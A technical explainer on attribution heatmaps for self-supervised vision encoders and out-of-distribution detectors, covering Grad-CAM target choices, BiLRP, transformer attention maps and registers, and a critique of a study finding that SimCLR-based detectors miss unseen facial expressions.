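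*HiLRP* (2026), which describes an attribution method for vision transformers, addresses the same cancellation. Its target is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. Because this target does not depend on the embeddings' scale, the relevance scores would sum to zero, so the method treats the denominator as a constant. Doing the same in Grad-CAM on pooled features gives the exact division above. A paper that reports only "cosine similarity" as its target omits whether the denominator was treated as a constant, which can change the sign of a region's score.

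### What a projection head changes

The zero-sum result can fail if the program computes the similarity from z, the output of the projection head, instead of from h. Close to a given image, a head made of linear layers and ReLUs acts as z = Jh + c, where J is a matrix and c collects the effects of the biases, the constants added in each layer. The cosine is still indifferent to the length of z, so its gradient with respect to z is perpendicular to z. But the sum of the map is now

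$$\sum_p L_p = \nabla_z f\cdot Jh = \nabla_z f\cdot(z-c) = -\nabla_z f\cdot c$$

Without biases, c is zero and the scores still cancel, but biases generally make their sum nonzero. For example, a head that adds (0, 1) to the pooled vector gives z = (2, 2), and the cells score +0.265 and −0.088. The total of 0.177 comes from the bias and has no simple relation to the similarity of 0.707. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales and shifts its inputs, can break the cancellation in the same way.

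Sammani and colleagues criticise the exact division for leaving out the head, which they think encodes invariance to the training augmentations. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain the training task. But a detector usually works on h, and SimCLR's h contains plenty of information about rotation that z has almost entirely lost. A region could therefore matter to the detector but barely affect a similarity computed from z.

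### Which region matched which

A separate map for each image can't show that, say, the ear in one picture matched the ear in the other. For a dot product between pooled embeddings, an exact table of pairs is available:

$$h\cdot h' = \frac{1}{ZZ'}\sum_p\sum_q F_p\cdot F'_q$$

Comparing the two-cell image with itself gives this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| **Right** | 0.75 | 1.25 |

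The rows add up to 3 and 2, the earlier label-free scores. More than a third of the right cell's score comes from its resemblance to the left cell, which the label-free map cannot show.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extend this kind of table to pixels with a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network and divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP runs LRP separately for every embedding coordinate φ_m, once for each image, and combines the results:

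$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(\varphi_m, x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\varphi_m, x')$$

The ⊗ operation multiplies every pixel score from one image by every pixel score from the other. A pair of pixels scores highly if both support the same coordinates. BiLRP needs two LRP runs per coordinate, so Eberle and colleagues first projected the embedding onto 100 random directions. There are also very many pixel pairs, so *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to learned representations, combines them into pairs of patches and leaves out those with scores close to zero.

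Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP against known answers by training a small network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the matches better than a simpler method, which multiplies gradients and inputs and added spurious negative links. Their proof that the pair scores add up to the similarity holds only for ReLU networks without biases. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a similar method, integrated Jacobians, which keeps the product but replaces the LRP rules with derivatives averaged along a path of interpolated inputs.

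On photographs, BiLRP revealed some odd matches in VGG-16, an ordinary classification network. In one pair, a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head. In another, the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of the picture, though a viewer would have attributed it to two large animals.

BiLRP should suit a nearest-neighbour detector particularly well. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance between two images is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. Explaining the similarity between a missed image and its k-th nearest training image is therefore nearly the same as explaining the OOD score, although BiLRP explains the dot product before any rescaling to length one. With face images, it could show which parts of the missed face matched which parts of the training face.

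### The training loss

The training loss is already a single number, which makes it a convenient target. For the contrastive loss, let s_ik be the similarity between pictures i and k, and let p_k be picture k's share of the sum in the denominator. If the program holds the other pictures fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_{k\neq i} p_k\,\nabla s_{ik} - \nabla s_{ij}\right)$$

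This contrasts the partner j with the pictures most easily confused with it, so the map shows which regions help or hinder the encoder in distinguishing this image from the others in the batch. The map can therefore change with the batch. The gradient shrinks as the partner's share approaches one, and normalisation then stretches a faint map to full brightness.

In *Learning Common Rationale to Improve Self-Supervised Representation for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition Problems*, Shu, van den Hengel and Liu made such maps for MoCo v2 encoders on photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, and found that they often highlighted the background. They then trained a small extra branch to predict the maps and used its predictions to weight the cells when pooling. This raised the score on a test of retrieving birds of the same species by 32.62 points, to 49.69%, so the maps must contain some useful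 information about where the birds are. But Shu and colleagues made the branch too simple to reproduce each map in full, so that it would learn only patterns common to many images. The improvement is good evidence for those common patterns but provides little evidence about any single heatmap.

The sign of the gradient also matters when explaining a loss. A loss falls as the model improves, so a positive gradient marks activations that make performance worse. Shu and colleagues describe their map as showing contributions to the task, but their printed formula differentiates the loss and then applies ReLU, which, taken literally, keeps the regions that hinder the task. The problem may only be in the notation, since their formula for classifiers omits the loss's usual minus sign. Anyone who copies the printed formula would need to reverse the gradient's sign before applying ReLU.

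In *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, Chen and colleagues use the triplet loss, which requires an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same class and a negative image n of another class:

$$y = \left[D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \delta\right]_+$$

D is the squared distance between embeddings of length one, δ is a margin, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. The loss is zero only when the anchor is at least δ closer to the positive than to the negative. Chen and colleagues found one triplet too unreliable, so they averaged the channel weights over 50 triplets with non-zero loss and kept only the 50 channels with the highest weights. On bird photographs, the average share of the heatmap inside the box around the bird was 61.5% with one triplet and 64.3% with 50. Keeping only the top 50 channels raised it to 76.0%, compared with 54.3% for a uniform map.

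They also tried the difference in distances without the margin or the brackets and found it much less accurate. The two targets have the same gradient whenever the loss is positive, so the gap in accuracy probably comes from which triplets enter the average. The triplet loss excludes those that the network already handles well, so the map describes the encoder's behaviour on difficult comparisons rather than in general.

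The sign is also a problem here. For embeddings of length one, D(a,p) − D(a,n) equals 2 cos(a,n) − 2 cos(a,p), so a positive channel weight means that strengthening the channel makes the anchor more like the wrong species relative to the right one. The heatmap can still highlight the bird, because the features that make two species look alike are also on the bird. A score based on a bounding box wouldn't show whether the highlighted features favor the right species or the wrong one.

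A test image has no label for forming triplets, so Chen and colleagues use the channel weights of its nearest training image. They reason that images with similar embeddings usually share visible attributes. This is reasonable for familiar images but doubtful for an OOD image that the detector missed, since its embedding may be close to the training data because the encoder did not capture the features that distinguish it.

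### Class proxies and reference sets

Bachhawat (2024), in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, avoids triplets by comparing the embedding with a proxy, a vector that stands for a class. The method, EmbeddingCAM, uses the target

$$y = h\cdot p_c$$

where p_c is the average of the rescaled embeddings of class c, itself rescaled to length one. The map shows which regions push the embedding towards that class. If h is a classifier's list of class scores and p_c has a 1 for class c and 0 elsewhere, the target is just the score of class c, and EmbeddingCAM becomes ordinary Grad-CAM. The dot product equals ‖h‖ cos θ, so a region can score highly by making the embedding longer as well as by turning it towards the class.

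Bachhawat also offers a version for a single unlabelled image, which uses the image's own rescaled embedding as the proxy. Its gradient points along h, so on the same embedding, this version, label-free attribution and the squared length all give the same normalised heatmap.

On the bird photographs, 78.9% of the heatmap lay inside the box when the targets were class proxies, and 77.6% when the target was the image's own embedding. The similarity of these results suggests that the measure mostly tests whether the heatmap falls on the bird. To show that the method is more stable than that of Chen and colleagues, Bachhawat compares standard deviations that appear to measure different things. The figure of about 0.004 for Bachhawat's method is the spread among eight trained models, while the 0.265 for Chen and colleagues' method is probably the spread among images.

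A proxy identifies what the image resembles but not what it should be distinguished from. Lin and colleagues supply both in a method called COCOA. The user picks a reference set C, called the corpus, and a contrast set F, called the foil, and the target is

$$y = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos(h,h_c) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u\in F}\cos(h,h_u)$$

This score is the dot product of the rescaled embedding with a fixed vector, the mean of the rescaled corpus embeddings minus the mean of the rescaled foil embeddings. If the corpus were photographs of smiling faces and the foil were photographs of frowning ones, the heatmap would show which regions make a face look more like the smiling set than the frowning set.

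Lin and colleagues tested their COCOA maps by starting from a blurred image, restoring the highest-scoring pixels first and tracking the probability that a linear classifier gave to the corpus class. On images from a different class than the corpus, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with the self-supervised method SimSiam, COCOA averaged 0.099, random pixel orders 0.070, and maps of similarity to the image's own embedding 0.061. The last result isn't surprising, because those maps explain the image's own embedding and not its resemblance to another class. COCOA used Integrated Gradients here, which averages gradients along a path between two images, so the figures support the choice of target but do not measure Grad-CAM.

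The COCOA paper also used the method to study the image alterations used in SimCLR's training, with the original photograph as the corpus and 1,500 random images as the foil. For an English springer spaniel, the map highlighted the dog's face in every altered copy that the classifier still recognised. After a 90-degree rotation, which was not among the training alterations, the classifier labelled the dog a llama and the map highlighted its body instead.

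Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA cannot explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about. If a detector misses smiles, for example, the smiling and frowning sets might have almost the same average embedding. The vector between the two averages would then be very short and mostly due to chance, but a normalised map would still have a bright region. Comparing the vector's length with the lengths obtained from random splits of the same images would help identify such cases.

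### A trained head, or the OOD score itself

A user who has labels can train a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings and explain one of its class scores:

$$y = w_c\cdot h + b_c$$

Because this target is linear in h, the values in the map before ReLU sum to the target, apart from the constant b_c. Researchers have measured the quality of such maps, but even a perfect map explains the new classifier, not the detector, and the classifier may rely on a direction that barely affects the detector.

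To explain what the detector did, the most direct target is the number it thresholds. For SSD, that is the squared Mahalanobis distance s, computed from the rescaled embedding e = h/‖h‖. Its gradient is

$$\nabla s(h) = \frac{2}{\lVert h\rVert}\,(I - ee^\top)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)$$

The factor I − ee⊤ removes the component along e, because the score does not depend on length. The map shows which regions make the image less typical by the detector's measure. By the zero-sum result, their contributions are exactly balanced by those of regions that make it more typical.

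When an OOD image is missed because its score was too low, the regions that kept the score low have negative values. Standard Grad-CAM hides these regions, so the user needs to reverse the sign of the target or, better, show both signs in different colours.

The gradient also tends to be small for the images that matter most, those the detector misses badly. Their scores are low, so e lies close to μ by the detector's measure, and the gradient shrinks with that distance. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the gradient of a squared Mahalanobis distance to change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean, and then scores the image again. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) notes that small changes of this kind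 typically alter the distance faster for ID than for OOD images. The size of the raw gradient may therefore be informative, but normalising the heatmap removes it.

Grad-CAM also cannot show how a missing feature affects an OOD score. An image can look unusual because it lacks a feature that most training images have. The channel for that feature then has an activation of zero, and Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's weight by its activation, so the missing feature adds nothing to the map.

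For a nearest-neighbour detector, the gradient of the score with respect to e is (e − e₍ₖ₎)/r_k, which points from the k-th nearest training embedding towards e. The heatmap therefore explains the distance to one stored image, and it can change abruptly if a slight alteration makes a different image the k-th nearest.

### Why the target has to be stated

The table shows how much depends on these choices, using the same two cells each time. The last row uses a simplified OOD score with mean μ = (0.8, 0) and identity covariance.

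| Target | A positive cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | lengthens the embedding | 6 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity to (1, 0) | increases resemblance to that image | +0.134 | −0.134 |
| Cosine similarity to (0, 1) | increases resemblance to that image | −0.268 | +0.268 |
| Corpus (1, 0), foil (0, 1) | favours the corpus over the foil | +0.402 | −0.402 |
| Simplified OOD score | makes the image less typical | −0.215 | +0.215 |

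After ReLU, the left cell is bright in three rows and blank in the other two, although neither the image nor the encoder has changed. Readers therefore cannot interpret a Grad-CAM heatmap of an encoder unless its makers state the target. If the target is "similarity," they also need to know which images served for comparison, whether the program used h or z, whether it held the length fixed, and which sign it kept.

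Published papers do not always say which output they differentiated. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of papers that apply the method to transformers, found that some left unclear whether the gradient came from an image-text similarity, a matching objective, a loss or some other output. It warns that the resulting heatmaps "do not necessarily explain the same object". Yang and colleagues also do not say which number they differentiated to produce the facial-expression heatmap they offer as evidence about their failed detector.

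## Attention maps and gradient maps in vision transformers

Many recent self-supervised encoders are vision transformers rather than ResNets, and the best known belong to the DINO family. A transformer uses attention weights to mix information from different parts of an image. Plotting those weights gives a heatmap and requires no gradient or target.

### From patches to an attention map

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses a linear layer to turn each patch into a vector, called a token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 patch tokens. The network adds a class token, which starts with the same learned values for every image and collects information from the patches layer by layer. The name comes from supervised classifiers, but DINO attaches no label to this token. The class token's final value often serves as the image's embedding.

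*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which gives different crops of one image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The training loss does not push the outputs for different images apart, so DINO is self-supervised but not contrastive. DINOv2 adds a task in which the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's tokens for those patches (*Two Global Crops Suffice*, 2026).

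Tokens exchange information through attention heads. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. For the class token, the head then computes

$$a_p = \frac{\exp(q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_p/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_p a_p v_p$$

Here a_p is the attention weight on token p, d is the length of the query, and o is the head's output. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The small DINO model has 12 layers with six heads each.

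A DINO attention map shows the class token's last-layer attention weights on the image patches, arranged in the patch grid and enlarged. It leaves out the class token's weight on itself. Caron and colleagues plotted each head in its own colour, and different heads often highlighted different objects. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes a version that averages the heads and uses the dot products of queries and keys. With 8-pixel patches and a 480-pixel image, the map has 3,600 cells (60×60), compared with 49 in a typical ResNet-50 heatmap.

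These attention maps follow objects surprisingly well. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the attention and compared them with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for a supervised transformer and 22.0% for one with random weights. Their appendix gives the same figures for masks that keep 80%, so one of the thresholds is probably an error. The contrastive method MoCo v2 reached 46.3%, so the effect is not specific to DINO. *Teaching Matters* (2022) also found comparable overlap for several self-supervised methods and much worse late-layer maps for supervised models. These comparisons only test where attention falls, whereas a detector of unfamiliar car models must also distinguish those models from familiar ones.

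### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

An attention weight determines how much of a patch's value vector the head adds to its output. The effect on the target also depends on what that vector contains. Suppose a head reads three patches with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target y is the first coordinate of the head's output. If the first coordinates of the three values are 0, 2 and −4, then

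$$y = 0.6\times 0 + 0.3\times 2 + 0.1\times(-4) = 0.2$$

The brightest patch in the attention map adds nothing to the target, while the dimmest one lowers it by 0.4. The map shows neither these contributions nor the bright patch's indirect effect. Because the weights must add up to 1, masking the bright patch before the softmax would raise the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and the target to 0.5.

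Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores, which leaves out the values and every other kind of layer. By the last layer, a patch token also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch of sky may bring in information about an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture. Like an Eigen-CAM map, an attention map is the same whichever OOD score is used.

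Rollout, an older method, is meant to account for mixing between layers. It averages the heads' attention maps in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection that carries each token past the heads, and multiplies the matrices together. This traces paths back to the original patches, but it assumes that information mixes linearly. It also ignores the value vectors, so it cannot distinguish patches that support an output from patches that oppose it.

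### Adding gradients to attention

The gradient of the target with respect to an attention weight supplies some of the missing information:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_p} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\cdot v_p$$

In the example, the gradients are 0, 2 and −4. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0, 0.6 and −0.4, the exact contributions to y.

Chefer and colleagues build this idea into rollout. For each layer b, they compute

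$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

where ∇A holds the gradients of the target with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. R is a relevance score computed with a modified form of LRP, the backward procedure that BiLRP uses. The average is over heads, and layer 1 is the one nearest the output. The class token's row of C, without its entry for itself, becomes the heatmap. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), they extended the approach to transformers that combine images and text.

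Both methods need a target and discard negative contributions, so the choice of target and sign matters as much as it does for Grad-CAM.

Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer is awkward. If the target depends only on the final class token, the final patch tokens have no effect on it, so their gradients are all zero and the heatmap is blank. This does not happen when the embedding includes an average of the patch tokens, as some do. Chefer and colleagues got around it by applying Grad-CAM to the class token's attention weights in the last layer, treating each head as a channel. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients within a channel, and here they differ from patch to patch:

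| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Weight × own gradient | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Grad-CAM before ReLU | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

The average gradient is −0.67, so ReLU blanks the whole map, including the patch that supports the target.

Chefer and colleagues compared the methods on a supervised transformer and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels and averaged the network's accuracy over that range. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are.

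| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0% | 45.6% |
| Rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0% | 54.2% |

Grad-CAM did worse than plain attention on both tests, and the averaging problem is a likely reason. Adding a gradient therefore does not automatically improve a map. Gradients also explain only a little of the winning method's lead. When Chefer and colleagues replaced them with the attention weights, the first figure rose only from 17.0% to 18.2%. However, the gradient-based maps can differ between two objects in the same photograph, an advantage that these averages don't measure.

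### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

In large transformers, attention maps often have isolated bright spots in the sky or on a blank wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens (about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image) had norms above 150. The original DINO did not have these outliers, but supervised and text-trained vision transformers did.

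The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to replace patches that closely resembled their neighbours. To find out what they contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% |
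| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm token therefore holds little information about its own patch but a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses uninformative patches to store this global information. This undermines the usual reading of a heatmap, because attention to a blank corner may carry information about the aeroplane to the class token. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that the encoder relied on the background.

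Gradient maps can have the same problem. Suppose a user applies Grad-CAM to the patch tokens as they enter the last block. DINO's transformer normalises each token before the attention heads use it, so making a patch token longer has no effect on the final class token. But Grad-CAM multiplies its channel weights by the unnormalised token, so a token ten times as long gets a score ten times as large. HiResCAM also fails there. It gives zero in every cell (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation) because the gradient is perpendicular to the token, as with cosine similarity. These results follow from the formulas and are not published measurements. Computing either map just after the normalisation avoids both problems.

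To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues add a few extra tokens, called registers, that the network can use for storage and that users discard at the end. Retraining DINOv2 with four registers eliminated the outliers. On PASCAL VOC 2007, it also raised the score of an object-finding method that relies on smooth feature maps from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below the 61.9% reached with the original DINO. For OpenCLIP, a text-trained model, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

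Registers store information about the whole image that high-norm patches would otherwise hold. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same model without a register. The class token can still draw on the registers, but a map of the patches doesn't show the attention that registers receive, so even a clean map may omit some of the information the class token uses.

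*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that these tokens reappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters and that four registers removed them. The registers had little effect on performance. ImageNet probe accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%, while the score for labelling every pixel in ADE20k scene images fell from 53.2 to 53.0. Registers in that model are therefore justified more by cleaner feature maps than by accuracy.

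*DINOv3* also reports an artefact that registers did not fix. A few channels took extremely large values in every patch and image, and the values grew with depth. Suppressing these channels during training hurt performance, but removing them afterwards made little difference. Channels that the trained model barely needs could therefore dominate a map built from raw activations alone. *DINOv3* recommends applying the final normalisation, which shrinks those channels, before using the features.

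It is still unclear how widely the account of high-norm patches applies. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines it in several architectures and labels the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers. That rule finds outliers in every model, even one that has none by Darcet and colleagues' definition, so the norms alone cannot show whether the account applies. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) similarly selects the top 2.37% of tokens from a small DINOv2 model. Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers in a model of that size, so these tokens may not be the kind of outlier they described.

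### Does focused attention mean a correct answer?

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common assumption that a compact bright region is a sign that a model has understood the image. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which answer written questions about images, and measured the attention from the answer's words to the image patches, averaged over heads, in the part of each model that generates text. They did not test gradients or the attention inside a vision encoder, and none of the three models is a purely self-supervised encoder. LLaVA's image encoder, for example, is CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

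Mann and colleagues summarised each attention map by its entropy, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention, and by the number of separate bright regions beyond the first. Across 3,090 questions about object presence, counting, spatial relations and general reasoning, neither measure correlated with whether the answer was correct. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of regions (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024).

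The two summaries also performed at chance on object-presence questions alone, with AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. This check was needed because pooling different kinds of question could have hidden real relationships by letting opposite patterns cancel out. In a sample of LLaVA's errors, about 15% had attention tightly focused on the relevant object, while about 22% of correct answers had scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining. The finding that the shape of attention doesn't predict correctness therefore seems solid. There is less evidence about its location, because neither summary records whether the bright region is on the right object.

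Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, which suggests that those patches mattered. However, Mann and colleagues report no comparison with masking a random 30%, so some of the loss may come simply from hiding that much of the image.

The attention maps also contained some information that the two summaries left out. A neural network trained on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725. A probe trained on LLaVA's internal activations at a single layer did much better, at 0.956. Corresponding probes reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

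## A detector that missed new facial expressions

The heatmap of a face with little gradient at the mouth comes from a study that Yang and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Heatmaps are a small part of the study. Yang and colleagues mainly argue that training without labels can leave an encoder with no information that distinguishes familiar classes from new ones, and they support this with a proof and a series of detection experiments. The heatmap illustrates their argument, so its value depends on what the proof and experiments establish without it.

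### The experiment on faces

The ICML Facial Expressions dataset contains 28,709 training faces and 7,178 test faces, each labeled anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Yang and colleagues used their adjacent test, which holds out 25% of the classes, here one or two of the seven expressions. They ran the experiment three times with different splits.

They resized every image to 64×64 pixels and trained a standard ResNet-50 with SimCLR for 500 epochs (passes through the training set), after ten warm-up epochs. They altered the images with random crops, mirroring, rotation, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. After each epoch they tested the embeddings with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they kept the version of the encoder that did best. This kind of classifier normally needs labels, so the labels of the familiar expressions probably influenced which version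 they kept. If this had any effect, it should have helped the encoder.

The detector used the two scores described earlier, the distance to a near neighbour and SSD's Mahalanobis distance. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues trained the same type of network to classify the familiar expressions. The baseline's OOD score was one minus its highest class probability, so a face counted as unfamiliar if the classifier was unsure about it.

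The classifier reached an AUROC of 70.8%. The SimCLR encoder reached 52.0% (±4.2) with the nearest-neighbour score and 55.0% (±4.5) with the Mahalanobis score. With only three runs and that much variation, neither SimCLR result is clearly better than guessing. The encoder's FPR95 figures were 95.0% and 95.1%, almost exactly what random scores would give. The classifier was not a good detector either, with an FPR95 of 88.2%.

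When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10 instead, the nearest-neighbour detector trained on faces had an AUROC of 99.7% and an FPR95 of 0.1%. This rules out the explanation that the training or scoring did not work. The detector could distinguish faces from other subjects, such as aeroplanes, but it failed when the OOD images were faces with new expressions.

### Cars, food and everyday objects

Yang and colleagues repeated the adjacent test on four other datasets. Stanford Cars has 196 classes and 16,185 images, and Food-101 has 101 dishes and 101,000 images. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Rotation" is another label-free method that trains a network to predict how far an image has been turned.

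| Training and score | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, class probability | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |

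SimCLR did worse than the classifier on every dataset, but the gap varied a lot. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 27.6 points above chance, compared with 35.3 for the classifier. On faces, it was 2 to 5 points above chance, compared with 20.8. So training without labels does not always ruin a detector on adjacent classes, though it nearly did on cars and faces. Food was in between.

The failure also occurs without contrastive learning. Yang and colleagues tested a diffusion model, a network that generates images. It hides parts of a picture in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in, and treats a poor match with the original as a sign that the picture is OOD. Its AUROC was between 51.6% and 55.3% on faces, cars and food, presumably because a model that can reconstruct familiar faces can reconstruct an unfamiliar expression about as well.

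CLIPN, a detector built on a model trained with images and captions, gave the most varied results. Its best version reached 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, well above the classifier, but no version exceeded 58.7% on faces. Yang and colleagues looked at examples from the captioned images and found that many car captions name the make and model, whereas pictures captioned "angry" often show no face, including one of an angry fist. This difference in captions is a plausible explanation for the results, and it fits their view that a detector needs training related to the labels. But they did not test it by changing the captions, and CLIPN differs from the other detectors in its training data as well as in having captions.

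Yang and colleagues prove that a finite random sample of images always has some chance of missing a class, but they do not show how large that chance is. It could be negligible, so the proof does not establish that adjacent classes matter in practice. Their point about classes that emerge later is more persuasive, though they give Second World War aircraft as a case where it does not apply. No new types will be added, so a careful collector could cover them all.

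### The label-blindness theorem

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to label blindness, in which an embedding contains no or almost no information about the labels that define ID and OOD. Their theorem gives conditions under which label blindness must occur.

The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to record A. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of those bits that knowing B saves, and it is zero when A and B are independent. Let X be the image, R the representation that the network computes from it, T the answer to the training task, and Y the label. The theorem assumes that training minimises

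$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;R) - \beta\, I(R;T)$$

The first term penalises the network for storing information about the image, and the second rewards it for storing what the task requires. The constant β sets the balance between them.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the image consists of two independent parts, X₁ and X₂, and that the task depends only on X₁ and the label only on X₂. They assume too that R is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the image that helps with the task. Under these assumptions, I(R; Y) = 0, which they call strict label blindness.

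A small example shows why. Suppose a set of portraits shows four people, each smiling in half of their pictures, and the task is to name the person. One representation records only the person, which takes 2 bits. Another records the person and whether they are smiling, which takes 3. Both contain the full 2 bits that the task needs, so their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = 2 - 2\beta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 3 - 2\beta$$

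The second is one bit worse for every value of β. In general, all sufficient representations get the same reward from the second term, so the loss favours the smallest, which records only the answer to the task. If that answer is independent of the label, so is the representation.

Choosing different training classes would not help. If smiling is independent of who is in the picture, removing all the frowning portraits leaves the same mix of people and does not change the training task. A detector whose only input is R then has no information about whether a face is smiling, so its scores for smiling and frowning faces have the same distribution and its AUROC is 50%.

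Exact independence is rare in real images, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover cases where the representation contains a little information about the label. If the label has K possible values and p is the probability of guessing it wrongly, then

$$H_b(p) + p\log_2(K-1) \;\geq\; H(Y) - I(R;Y)$$

where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For a detector, the label is simply ID or OOD, so K = 2 and the second term on the left disappears. Suppose half the test images are OOD. If the representation contains no information about which ones, every detector is wrong at least 50% of the time. With 0.1 bits the minimum is 31.6%, and with 0.5 bits it is 11.0%. A small amount of information therefore guarantees an unreliable detector, which Yang and colleagues call approximate label blindness.

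The inequality gives the lowest error rate that any detector could achieve with a given amount of information, but a bad detector can do much worse. Even if an embedding contains the full bit that separates familiar from unfamiliar expressions, a poorly chosen score can still perform at chance. An AUROC of 52% is therefore what we would expect from a label-blind encoder, but it doesn't prove that the encoder is label-blind.

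### Whether SimCLR meets the assumptions

The theorem applies to SimCLR only if its training task is independent of expression and its encoder discards everything unnecessary for that task, and neither condition holds strictly.

SimCLR can use any visible feature that differs between photographs and survives the alterations, including facial expression. If a batch contains two photographs of the same face with different expressions, the expression may be one of the best ways to tell them apart. Within the training set, the embedding cannot be strictly independent of the expression label, because it identifies the photograph and each photograph has only one expression. SimCLR could identify the photographs by memorising them, without learning anything useful for new faces, but the strict version of the theorem still would not apply.

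A weaker claim is still plausible, that the encoder learns little about expression because hair, lighting, pose and face shape may identify most photographs without much help from it. How much the encoder does learn about expression would have to be measured.

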